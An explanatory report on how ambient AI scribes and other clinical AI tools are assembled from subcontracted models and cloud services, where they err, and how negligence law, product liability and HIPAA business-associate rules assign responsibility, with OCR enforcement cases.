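# Who answers when subcontracted AI services fail in healthcare

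## How a clinical AI tool is assembled and where it can fail

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a machine-learning model to do part of the work of patient care. Some tools flag suspicious shadows on scans, some rank patients by their risk of getting worse, and some write up conversations between doctors and patients. Hospitals mostly buy these tools, and the seller has usually built its product from other companies' parts. The core is often a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that other companies build products on, and the product runs on computers that the seller rents. When a tool harms a patient or exposes medical records, the hospital, the seller and the seller's suppliers may all have contributed. Contracts, regulators and courts then determine which of them is responsible.

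In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The survey covered nearly 1,700 physicians in January and February, according to the trade news site Fierce Healthcare. The most common uses were summarizing research and documenting care. The 81% counts any professional use, including by doctors who only look up studies with a chatbot. For software that writes clinical notes, *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of nearly a third of medical groups using it by early 2024, and counts more than 90 products on the market.

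### One visit through an ambient scribe

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose a pregnant woman comes to a hospital clinic because her baby has been moving less than usual. The doctor puts a phone on the desk with the scribe running and takes her history, and she mentions that she is allergic to aspirin. A draft note is ready soon after she leaves.

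The phone's microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, and the app sends it to the integrator, the company that builds a model into a clinical product and sells it to hospitals. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) points out that every later stage works from the output of the stage before it and has no access to the visit itself. If the doctor sees a rash but does not mention it aloud, it will not appear in the note.

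A speech model then converts the audio into a transcript. It picks a sequence of words that fits both the sound and the patterns in its training data, so an unusual drug name can come out as an ordinary word. Other software labels each voice as doctor, patient or relative. If a label is wrong, the doctor's question about chest pain can appear in the note as the patient's complaint, even when the words are transcribed correctly. The integrator may have its own speech model, pay another company for one, or download an open one for free.

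Next, a language model receives the transcript and instructions about the note's format, and writes the draft by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far. This model often comes from a model vendor, a company that makes a foundation model and sells access to it. The draft reads smoothly whether or not it is right, and Kuhn warns that this may discourage the doctor from checking it closely.

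A cloud host, the company whose computers store the data or run the model, keeps the transcript, the draft and sometimes the audio. A software connector links the scribe to the hospital's electronic health record and copies the draft into the patient's chart. The doctor reads, corrects and signs it. Clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign, even when software wrote the draft.

Companies combine these steps in different ways, but a common arrangement looks like this:

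| Step | Usual supplier | Whom the supplier has a contract with | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Integrator | Hospital | Audio of the visit and the patient's identity |
| Transcription | Integrator or speech-model vendor | Integrator; nobody, if the model was a free download | Audio; nothing, if the integrator runs the model itself |
| Drafting | Model vendor | Integrator, or a cloud host that resells the model | Transcript, instructions and draft |
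| Storage | Cloud host | Integrator | Everything in storage, unless encryption locks it out |
| Entry in the record | Record-system company or connector firm | Hospital or integrator | Finished note and the chart it goes into |
| Signature | Clinician | Hospital | Draft note; audio only if somebody kept it |

The hospital contracts directly with only some of these companies and often cannot list the others. The patient deals only with the hospital and the clinician. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from an industry coalition that advises the US government, describes health care organizations as knowing little about the subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source parts behind the products they buy. Some chains are shorter because one company can be both integrator and connector, as when the record-system company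 Epic offers a scribe inside its own software.

### The roles in the chain

Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, propose a way to list everyone who influences a tool's output. They divide the supply chain into four components and name the roles within each:

- Data: creators, who produce or label it; hosts, who store it; aggregators, who define a collection without necessarily storing it; and users, who select it.
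- Models: creators, hosts and users.
- Programs, meaning the ordinary code around the model: developers, who write it; integrators, who set it up and may control its standing instructions; hosts and users.
- Infrastructure, meaning hardware, networks and storage: developers, integrators, hosts and users.

One company can hold several roles. In the scribe example, the model vendor is the model's creator, and also its host if it runs the model on its own servers. The cloud host is an infrastructure host. The company that sells the scribe develops and integrates the program, and is also a model user because it chose the model. The hospital is a program user and also a data creator, because the conversations in its clinics are the data. The taxonomy helps a hospital work out whom to ask about a given risk, but it does not assign legal responsibility. Sheh and Geappen observe that end-users tend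 to carry the most risk and liability while knowing the least about the system.

In one example, a hospital installs a chatbot to advise its doctors. The chatbot ordinarily uses a medical model to interpret certain inputs. When that model is unavailable, the chatbot switches to a general one, but nothing on the screen changes, so the doctors go on relying on its answers as before. The hospital could forbid unannounced switches or require the integrator to display a notice whenever the medical model is down, but only if it knows that the chatbot uses two models.

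Sheh and Geappen's example is hypothetical, but switching to a backup when a service fails is ordinary engineering practice, and an ambient scribe could do the same with its speech model. The backup might be worse at drug names, but the notes would look no different, so the doctor would have no reason to read them more carefully. Any resulting harm would come from the integrator's decision to hide the switch, since both models would have worked as their makers intended.

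### Wrong output and lost data

Wrong output is a false or missing statement in what the tool produces. In the example, the draft leaves out the aspirin allergy and the doctor signs it. Weeks later a colleague reads the chart and prescribes aspirin, which doctors commonly give in low doses during pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Any company whose work affected the draft's wording may have contributed to the error, and so may the doctor who signed it.

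Data can be lost or misused even when the note has no errors. A thief might copy recordings from the cloud host, or a supplier might train its next model on transcripts without permission. The relevant companies are those that held a copy of the data, and a scribe makes many copies. Kuhn lists recordings, transcripts, drafts and metadata that vendors or health systems may keep outside the medical record, and notes that conversations also contain details about relatives who never gave consent.

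Patients sometimes learn of these companies only from a consent form. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker, received such a form when she took her child to the doctor. It asked for permission to share audio of the visit with vendors that included Microsoft Azure, a cloud host. She refused to sign. The health system, John Muir Health, said it complies with state and federal privacy laws.

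### Whisper in medical transcription

Wrong output can begin with a supplier far up the supply chain from the hospital. A well-known example is Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released in 2022. It sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke, which engineers call hallucinations.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invented text. In April and May 2023, they ran it on 13,140 short clips from AphasiaBank, an archive of research interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. They looked for passages that changed between runs and were longer than the human transcript, reasoning that invented text seldom comes out the same way twice. They confirmed by hand that 187 clips, or 1.4%, had invented text in their transcripts. Of these transcripts, 38% contained content they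 judged harmful, such as violence, made-up health conditions or a false web address. The rate of invention was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and it was higher in clips with longer stretches of non-speech.

Those figures are out of date. When the team reran the 187 clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text in only 12 of them. The clips were also sentence-length extracts from interviews in which people retold fairy tales or described pictures, so the 1.4% is not an error rate for medical visits. It was probably too low even for the interviews, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both of the transcripts it compared.

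OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains," but Burke and Schellmann reported that by October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based medical scribe from Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. (Schellmann was also one of Koenecke's co-authors.) Nabla erased the original audio, citing data safety, so nobody could later compare a note with what the patient had told the doctor.

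Nabla disputed the implication. Its engineers Raison and Humeau wrote in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that the company had used 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio to train its own model, built on Whisper. Nabla's software also splits each note into single facts and has a language model check each one against the transcript and the patient's context. The company stores audio only if the clinician opts in and the patient consents. Nabla (2024) later reported that, in its own test, its model was immune to the errors Koenecke's team had found. The fact check can also fail, because any sentence the speech model invents is in the transcript, and the check may well confirm it. Only the doctor's memory of the visit could then keep it out of the chart.

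A product may also have this flaw even if its maker never installed Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) explains that developers trained newer speech models, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper had produced. A later version of Whisper itself, large-v3, still has the flaw. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) gave it recordings that contained no speech, and it wrote text for 86.88% of them. They cut the rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals. Silence and noise are the hardest case for such a model, and a normal consultation contains far more speech.

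### What newer tests of scribes found

More recent studies test whole scribes. Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five products between December 2024 and February 2025. The four that supplied transcripts made an average of 13.9 substantive errors per visit, but only 19.5% of those errors reached the note. The notes still omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of the key clinical facts, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. Omissions are harder to spot than strange sentences because the doctor has to remember what ought to be there. One simulated patient was a pregnant woman whose baby was moving less, and two of the five products left out her aspirin allergy. In another case the doctor ordered immediate admission and a specific antibiotic for sepsis. The only free product wrote that the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics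 only if tests confirmed an infection, an error the raters judged potentially fatal.

Real clinics have reported lower rates. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis rated 356 drafts from their own visits in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% of drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. The physicians were volunteers who judged the drafts from memory, usually some hours later, so they may have missed omissions that a checklist would catch. Editing data for 960 drafts showed that physicians left 14.9% unchanged, though some of those may have needed no changes.

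UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarizes a test by researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same five recorded visits. Raters who did not know which notes were which scored the human notes higher every time. The clinicians were working from recordings, however, and a doctor in the middle of a full clinic might not write as well.

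Individual errors can show which step in the chain failed. In a test consultation described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. The speech model may have transcribed every word correctly, with the error introduced later. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language cardiology clinic where speech recognition seems to have turned the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. The clinic's scribe also wrote that a patient should continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described a history of cancer. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes carried a human interpreter's errors into the note.

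Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England found such errors in patients' records, including wrong drug names and diagnoses. The article adds that none of the 27 scribe products in use in England is regulated as a medical device. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also lists ambient listening products among those the US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate.

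### Negligence, product liability and HIPAA

Negligence is the legal rule that people and organizations must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States it is mostly state law. An injured patient has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused an injury that led to real loss. Medical malpractice is negligence by a health professional, usually judged by what a competent professional in the same field would have done. In the scribe example, a court would ask whether a careful doctor would have noticed the missing allergy before signing. It could ask separately whether the hospital took care in choosing the scribe and whether the integrator took care in testing it, since more than one party can be negligent for the same injury.

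Product liability law covers harm from defective products and focuses more on the product than on the seller's conduct. Courts recognize manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its design, as well as design defects and inadequate warnings or instructions. In most states, a company that sells a product with a manufacturing defect is liable even if it took every precaution. For designs and warnings, many courts ask whether a safer design or a better warning was reasonably available. The patient in the example might argue that a scribe should highlight allergies for the doctor to confirm, or that the integrator should have warned doctors how often its notes leave things out. She would first have to persuade the court that the software is a "product", and American courts have differed on that question.

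HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main US health privacy law. It limits how organizations may use and share protected health information (PHI), the identifiable health data that the law covers, and requires them to secure that data and report breaches. It applies to covered entities, which are health care providers, health plans and clearinghouses (companies that convert billing data between formats). It also applies to business associates, which are companies that handle PHI for a covered entity or another business associate. Before handling PHI, a business associate must sign a business associate agreement (BAA), a contract that sets out what it may do with the data. In the example, the hospital is a covered entity and the integrator is its business associate, and similar duties apply to the integrator's suppliers. The Office for Civil Rights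 (OCR) in the US health department enforces the law and can impose fines, but patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself. The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that some AI vendors are unwilling to sign a hospital's BAA. A hospital that sends PHI to a business associate without a BAA is breaking the law.

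## How HIPAA duties pass from hospital to vendor to subcontractor

In the scribe example, HIPAA puts duties on the hospital, the integrator, the model vendor and the cloud host, although the hospital may never have dealt with the last two.

Most of these duties come from regulations that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), OCR's parent department, wrote under the statute. Its Privacy Rule limits how PHI is used and shared, its Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic PHI, and its Breach Notification Rule requires breaches to be reported.

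### Who becomes a business associate

*General Administrative Requirements*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a business associate as a person or company that "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" PHI on behalf of a covered entity, for a function the rules regulate. The definition excludes the covered entity's own workforce, which means anyone, paid or unpaid, whose work the covered entity directly controls. A volunteer who types up notes under a nurse's direction is therefore part of a hospital's workforce, but a company that sells note-writing software is not. Health information can be spoken as well as written, so the audio of a visit is also PHI.

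The definition also covers any subcontractor that does one of those four things on behalf of a business associate. A subcontractor is someone to whom a business associate "delegates a function, activity, or service." The integrator is the hospital's business associate and delegates the drafting to the model vendor, so the model vendor is a business associate too. If the model vendor keeps PHI on servers rented from another firm, that firm is also a business associate. The same rule applies to each further subcontractor that handles PHI.

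Under the original HIPAA rules, a vendor that mishandled PHI generally answered only to the hospital, for breaking its contract. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which made business associates directly liable to the government, and in January 2013 HHS issued the Omnibus Rule, which extended that liability to subcontractors. HHS (2013) explained that protection would otherwise lapse as soon as a vendor subcontracted work, and that some vendors could avoid liability by subcontracting it. In its example, a claims administrator hires a shredding company, which must itself follow the Security Rule on disposing of electronic records.

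Many commenters opposed the extension, arguing that Congress had not intended it, that hospitals would start demanding contracts with every subcontractor, and that the risk of liability would drive companies out of health care work. HHS replied that Congress had meant to protect the information no matter who handled it for a hospital. It also pointed out that hospitals do not need contracts with subcontractors.

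A company can be a business associate without signing a business associate agreement (BAA). According to HHS's *What if a HIPAA covered entity (or business associate) uses a CSP* (cloud service provider), a host that handles protected health information for a hospital must follow the HIPAA rules even if the two have no BAA. The hospital also violates the rules by using the host without one. HHS's Office for Civil Rights has settled with a covered entity that stored the data of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA.

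A host may not know that a customer has put PHI on its servers. HHS allows a defense if the host corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known of it, and OCR can extend that period. The host can come into compliance, return the data securely, or destroy it if the customer agrees. It loses the defense if it was unaware only because of its own willful neglect, meaning a conscious failure to meet its obligations or reckless indifference to them. The same defense is open to every covered entity and business associate, so it could also help a chatbot company if a doctor used its ordinary consumer service, without permission, to tidy up a note.

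### What each agreement must contain

Section 164.502(e) of the regulations lets a hospital share PHI with a business associate if the hospital first obtains "satisfactory assurances" that the business associate will protect it. The assurances must be in writing, normally as a BAA. A business associate may share PHI with a subcontractor on the same condition. The hospital does not have to obtain assurances from the subcontractor, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Bricker Graydon's annotated *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. In the scribe chain, the hospital signs with the integrator, and the integrator signs with the model vendor and the cloud host.

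Section 164.504(e) lists what a BAA must contain, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) carries the official text. The agreement has to define what the vendor may do with the PHI and, with narrow exceptions, cannot permit anything that the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital itself to do. The vendor must promise to:

- use and disclose PHI only as the agreement or the law allows;
- protect it with appropriate safeguards, and follow the Security Rule for electronic PHI;
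- report any use or disclosure that the agreement does not allow, including breaches;
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions and conditions;
- make PHI available so that patients can see it, have it corrected, and learn of certain disclosures;
- follow the Privacy Rule wherever it carries out one of the hospital's own duties under that rule;
- open its internal practices, books and records on PHI to HHS;
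- return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible, and go on protecting whatever it cannot return or destroy.

The hospital must also have the right to end the contract if the vendor violates an important term.

Section 164.314(a) adds contract terms for electronic PHI. Under the text reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, the vendor must report "any security incident of which it becomes aware," a wider category than breaches because it includes failed attempts to get into a system. The contract between a business associate and its subcontractor must contain the same terms, and section 164.504(e) has an equivalent requirement for the privacy terms.

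Each contract repeats the limits of the one above it, so a subcontractor's permission to use PHI can be narrower than that of the company that hired it, but not broader. If the hospital's BAA lets the integrator use transcripts only to produce notes, the integrator cannot let the model vendor use them to improve its models. If the vendor's standard terms reserve that right, the integrator breaks its BAA with the hospital by accepting them. The model vendor would have trouble spotting the conflict because it sees only its contract with the integrator.

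If a vendor breaks its BAA, the company that hired it can sue for breach of contract, and OCR can act against the vendor directly. HHS's cloud guidance gives three grounds for direct liability: using or disclosing PHI without authority, failing to safeguard it, and failing to report a breach. Direct liability matters most for companies far down the chain. The hospital ordinarily cannot sue the model vendor for breach of contract because the two have no contract, but OCR can still investigate the model vendor.

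### Cloud hosts, conduits and model vendors

During the 2013 rulemaking, several document storage companies asked HHS to treat them like the postal service, arguing that they stored records but did not look at them. HHS had an exception for "conduits," companies that only carry information, such as the US Postal Service, United Parcel Service and internet service providers. A telephone company may occasionally see PHI while checking that data has reached its destination, and HHS did not think this should make it a business associate.

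HHS refused to extend the conduit exception to storage companies. It reasoned that a carrier has only a brief opportunity to look at PHI, while a storage company has one for as long as it holds the records. HHS added the word "maintains" to the definition of business associate to make clear that the definition covers storage companies. A conduit may store data temporarily, but only as part of transmitting it.

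Under HHS guidance on cloud computing, a host that holds only encrypted data and has no key is still a business associate. Cloud companies had later raised a stronger version of the storage companies' argument, because a host without the key cannot read the records. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, but it does not stop malware from corrupting it or an outage from making it unavailable when a doctor needs it. The host also controls the administrative tools that run its servers, and an intruder who took over those tools could do damage without reading any records.

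The guidance does let such a host leave passwords and user accounts to the customer, as long as only the customer decides who can view the data and both confirm the division in writing. The host must still protect its own administrative tools, but it is not responsible for failures that are solely the customer's fault. It also must not lock a customer out of its own PHI, which HHS regards as an improper use of the data even if the host cannot read it.

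Some companies both carry and store data. HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a "conduit"* explains that such a company is a business associate for the transmission as well as for the storage. Applied to the scribe, these tests give the following results:

| Company | What it does with PHI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Receives the audio and keeps the draft | Business associate of the hospital |
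| Cloud host, with or without the key | Maintains the stored files | Business associate of the integrator |
| Model vendor running the model on its own servers | Receives the transcript and creates the draft | Business associate of the integrator |
| Model vendor whose model a cloud host runs | Nothing, if no transcript reaches it | Not a business associate for this work; the cloud host is |
| Maker of a speech model that the integrator downloaded | Nothing | Not a business associate |
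| Internet provider | Carries the data | Conduit |

Vendors are most likely to dispute the entry for a model vendor running its own model. The conduit exception looks like a weak defense for them, even if they offer zero data retention, a contract setting under which they do not store prompts and outputs after answering. A vendor might say that its contact with PHI is then as brief as an internet provider's, but the exception covers only transmission, and HHS wrote in 2013 that an organization that needs access to PHI to perform its service is not a conduit. A language model must process the transcript to draft a note. The vendor also "receives" the transcript and "creates" the draft before it deletes either. Zero data retention is still useful because a thief cannot steal transcripts that the vendor no longer has.

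A transcript usually remains PHI even without the patient's name. Information remains PHI if there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify the patient, and a conversation about a rare illness in a small town may meet that standard. Data falls outside the rules only if an organization has de-identified it by a HIPAA-approved method.

### When one company answers for another's violation

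Each company is liable for its own violations. Under eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, if more than one company is responsible for the same violation, HHS penalizes each of them. Before annual inflation adjustments, the minimum penalty for one violation ranges from $100, if the company could not reasonably have known about it, to $50,000, if the company willfully neglected its duties and did not correct the violation within 30 days. A hospital can also be liable because of something its integrator did, and an integrator because of something its subcontractor did, if the company that did it was acting as an agent or the company that hired it knew about it.

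An agent acts on behalf of another person or company, called the principal, and under its control. A covered entity is liable for violations that its agent, which may be a business associate, commits within the scope of the agency. Business associates are liable for their own agents in the same way. The principal is liable even if it did not know about the violation and was not careless. Before 2013, a hospital was exempt from this liability for a business associate if it had signed a proper contract and had not ignored a known pattern of violations. The Omnibus Rule removed that exemption. Cohen Healthcare Law's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule Part 3* warns that a BAA does not protect a hospital from liability for a vendor that is its agent.

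Under HHS's 2013 commentary, whether a vendor is the hospital's agent depends on the facts, mainly on whether the hospital has the authority to give the vendor instructions while the work is under way. If the hospital can only renegotiate the contract or sue for breach, the vendor is generally an independent contractor. A vendor can still be an agent even if the agreement calls it a contractor.

By this test most companies in a scribe chain are contractors. An integrator sells much the same software to many hospitals. A hospital can choose settings, complain about errors and cancel, but it cannot direct the integrator's engineers day to day. The integrator has even less control over a large model vendor or cloud host, whose standard terms it may have had to accept unchanged. The answer could differ for a firm that builds a custom tool inside one hospital and takes daily direction from that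 hospital's managers.

If the vendor is an agent, the hospital is liable only for what the vendor did within the scope of the agency. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *The Omnibus Rule Changes to HIPAA HITECH Enforcement and Penalties* lists questions HHS asks to determine scope, including whether the hospital could control the conduct, whether vendors commonly act that way to provide the service, and whether the hospital could reasonably have expected it. An agent can violate its BAA and still act within scope, as in HHS's example of a vendor that sends a health plan more information than a payment requires. A vendor's employee who stole records to sell would probably be acting outside the scope.

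Knowledge can make a company liable even if the vendor is an independent contractor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) provides that a business associate breaks the rules if it knew of a "pattern of activity or practice" by which its subcontractor seriously violated their contract, but did not take reasonable steps to stop it. If those steps fail, it must end the contract where feasible. Hospitals have the same duty regarding their own business associates. For example, if an integrator learned that its model vendor was repeatedly keeping transcripts it had promised to delete, sending one complaint and continuing as before would not be enough.

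A hospital whose vendors are contractors is therefore fairly safe from liability if it signs a BAA and never hears of a problem, so it has little reason to look for one. It still cannot ignore the risks altogether under HIPAA. Under HHS's cloud guidance, a customer should understand the service it is buying well enough to analyze the risks to its PHI.

### How long patients may wait to hear of a breach

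The difference between a contractor and an agent also affects how soon patients learn of a data breach. eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* requires a covered entity to notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. A business associate has the same time limit for notifying the covered entity. A subcontractor notifies the business associate that hired it, according to HHS's cloud guidance. Each company's 60 days start on the day it discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

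Suppose the cloud host discovers on January 1, 2027 that an intruder has copied a set of visit recordings. If each party takes the full 60 days, the host tells the integrator on March 2, the integrator tells the hospital on May 1, and the hospital tells the patients on June 30. That is 180 days after the discovery, and the theft may have happened well before it. If the recordings leaked from a company working for the model vendor, one more company would have to pass on the notice, and the limit would be 240 days.

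These are outer limits. A hospital that had a complete list of patients on May 1 and waited until June 30 for no good reason would break the rule against unreasonable delay.

Agency shortens the wait because the law treats an agent's knowledge as its principal's. If the integrator is the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days begin when the integrator finds out, even if the integrator has not yet passed the news on. The hospital could miss its deadline without having heard of the breach. Contracts can also set much shorter limits for vendors, and hospitals with any bargaining power should ask for them:

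| Arrangement | Integrator's discovery | Hospital's discovery | Latest notice to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent contractors | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 180 |
| Integrator is the hospital's agent | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 120 |
| Host is the integrator's agent | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 120 |
| Both are agents | Day 0 | Day 0, arguably | Day 60 |
| Contractors who must report within five days | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 70 |

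The hospital keeps its own 60 days in every row, since a vendor contract does not change them. The fourth row is less certain because the host is the integrator's agent and may not be the hospital's. A court would have to decide whether the host's knowledge passes through the integrator to the hospital.

The duty to notify covers only "unsecured" PHI, so a host need not tell its customer if a thief copies data encrypted to HHS's standard but does not get the key. For unsecured PHI, the law presumes that an improper use or disclosure is a breach. A company can rebut the presumption by showing a low probability that the PHI was compromised, based on what the data contained, who got it, whether that person viewed it, and what the company did to reduce the risk.

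A vendor's breach notice must identify the affected patients as far as possible. A host that cannot read its customers' files may be unable to do this, and the integrator then has to work out whose recordings were involved. The hospital must also notify HHS, and if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, it must tell prominent news outlets there.

### What HIPAA does not cover

None of these duties requires a scribe's note to be accurate. The Security Rule protects the "integrity" of electronic PHI, but only against improper changes or destruction. HHS's cloud guidance gives malware as an example. If the scribe omits the aspirin allergy from its first draft, nothing has been improperly changed or destroyed, so the integrity requirement doesn't address the error. HIPAA's closest provision is the patient's right to ask the hospital to correct her record, which a BAA must require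 vendors to support, but she would first have to read the note and notice the omission.

Whether HIPAA applies to a company also depends on whom the company works for. HHS explained in 2013 that a company offering personal health records is a business associate only for the records it offers on behalf of a covered entity. If a patient records a visit with an app she chose herself, HIPAA generally does not cover the company that receives the recording.

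Court decisions bar patients from suing under HIPAA. In *Acara v. Banks* (2006), a patient sued her doctor in federal court, alleging that he had disclosed her medical information during a deposition without her consent. The trial court dismissed the case and the Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed, holding that Congress had given enforcement to HHS and had not given individuals a right to sue. Other federal courts have reached the same conclusion.

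A patient can instead file a written complaint with HHS, normally within 180 days of when she knew or should have known of the violation. HHS must investigate if a preliminary review points to willful neglect, and may investigate in other cases. It has six years from a violation to begin penalty proceedings. State law may offer her more, because HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in place and some state courts accept HIPAA's requirements as evidence of what a careful provider should have done.

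### The proposed Security Rule and the 2026 Privacy Rule

Hospitals can currently rely on the promises vendors make in their business associate agreements (BAAs). In January 2025 HHS proposed a revision of the Security Rule that would require hospitals to obtain written verification from each business associate, at least once every 12 months, that the required technical safeguards were in place. Someone with suitable cybersecurity expertise would have to analyze the vendor's systems, and the vendor would have to certify that the analysis was accurate.

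The proposal would also require a business associate to tell its customer within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan for maintaining or restoring systems in an emergency, such as a ransomware attack. The 60-day limit for reporting breaches would stay, so the hospital would learn of the emergency within a day but could wait much longer to learn whose data was breached. The notice and verification requirements would also apply between a business associate and its subcontractors, so the hospital would receive the integrator's verification and the integrator would receive the cloud host's.

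The new Security Rule was still a proposal in early December 2026, although many web pages describe it as final, and vendors had no legal duty to follow it. HHS has delayed the final version to July 2027. For now, a hospital that wants yearly verification or 24-hour notice has to require it in the contract.

The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026, by contrast, are final. HHS published them on November 19, and they take effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit agency GAO. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives July 19, 2027 as the compliance deadline. The July 2027 date also applies to the expected Security Rule, so the two rules are easy to confuse.

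The new rule gives a hospital 15 calendar days, down from 30, to answer a patient's request for her own records. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, also lists free transfers to personal health apps, fee schedules that providers must post online, and wider sharing of data with social services. None of these changes alters who is a business associate or what a BAA must contain. They affect vendors indirectly, because a BAA must already require a vendor to make PHI available when a patient asks for it. If an integrator's contract gives it 20 days to hand over records, the hospital will have to renegotiate before the new deadline applies.

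## What enforcement against healthcare vendors has shown

In the first half of 2026, business associates were involved in 43% of the large health data breaches that companies reported to OCR, up from an average of 20% between 2009 and 2017. *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026) takes these figures from an analysis of OCR's public breach list by the trade publication HIPAA Journal. A business associate involved in a breach was not necessarily at fault, and one vendor's breach can produce several reports if its customers report separately. The rise is still large, and two of the three biggest health data breaches on record happened at business associates.

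OCR settles most of the cases in which it seeks money. In a resolution agreement, the company pays an agreed sum without admitting liability and corrects the problems while OCR monitors it, generally for two or three years. If the two sides cannot agree, OCR can impose a fine. HHS's *Resolution Agreements* is a public list of these settlements and fines from 2008 to August 2025, and most of them concern hospitals, doctors' practices and insurers.

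State attorneys general can also enforce HIPAA, a power Congress gave them in 2009, along with their own states' consumer protection and data security laws. Federal and state regulators sometimes both act against the same vendor. In May 2025 OCR settled with Comstar, an ambulance billing company, over a ransomware attack. In January 2026 the Connecticut and Massachusetts attorneys general obtained another $515,000 from Comstar for failing to safeguard patients' information.

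### Early cases

In June 2016 OCR announced a $650,000 settlement with Catholic Health Care Services, which provided management and computer services to nursing homes in the Philadelphia area. A thief had taken a work iPhone that held the records of 412 residents and had neither a password nor encryption. This was one of the first cases in which OCR collected directly from a business associate.

A month later, Oregon Health & Science University, a covered entity, agreed to pay $2.7 million to settle an OCR case over patient data stored on a cloud server without a business associate agreement. The university had also had unencrypted laptops stolen, so the payment was not for the missing agreement alone. Other providers paid between $31,000 and $1.55 million in settlements that year and the next that centered on business associate agreements.

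The 2023 case against MedEvolve, an Arkansas company that sells billing and practice-management software, involved the same problem between a vendor and its own subcontractor. According to HHS's *MedEvolve, Inc. Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan*, the company left a file server holding the records of 230,572 patients of two customers open to the internet from January 1 to May 4, 2018, and at least one outsider looked at the records. MedEvolve paid $350,000. OCR's grounds were that the company had disclosed PHI, that its risk analysis was inadequate, and that it had no BAA with one of its subcontractors. A risk analysis is the review of threats to electronic PHI that the Security Rule requires of every covered entity and business associate.

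The missing BAA was MedEvolve's own violation, and OCR did not name the subcontractor or blame it for the leak. An integrator that sent transcripts to a model vendor without a BAA would commit the same violation, even if the vendor kept them secure.

### Four recent cases

BST & Co., a New York accounting firm that received PHI in a client's financial records, discovered ransomware on part of its network on December 7, 2019. OCR concluded that BST had not done a thorough risk analysis, and HHS (2025) announced a $175,000 settlement in August 2025. HHS did not state how many patients the attack affected, but the figure usually given is about 170,000.

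Consociate, which administers health plans for employers, had a similar case. An attacker got in through a phishing message and spent six months in its systems before releasing ransomware in January 2021. One server held the PHI of about 136,539 people. In December 2025, Consociate signed an agreement with HHS to pay $225,000. OCR alleged only that the company lacked a thorough risk analysis. It did not allege late notice, although Consociate had reported the attack in November and December 2021, some ten months after finding the ransomware.

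MMG Fusion, a Maryland software company, helps dental practices market themselves and contact their patients. In December 2020 an intruder accessed patients' names, contact details, birth dates and appointment times, and the data later turned up on the dark web. MMG did not tell the practices about the breach. OCR opened its investigation only after someone complained in early 2023. HHS (2026) put the number of people affected at about 15 million and announced in March 2026 that MMG had paid $10,000, an amount that reflected the company's financial condition.

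HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with MMG, dated June 30, 2025, required the company to give OCR an assessment of the breach and a complete list of affected customers within 30 days. Once OCR approved the assessment, MMG had another 30 days to prove that it had notified those customers "to the extent possible." The practices could therefore have waited more than four and a half years for a notice that was due within 60 days, and their patients could have waited longer. An executive of HIQOR Dental, acting as MMG's successor, signed the agreement, which also binds any later successor.

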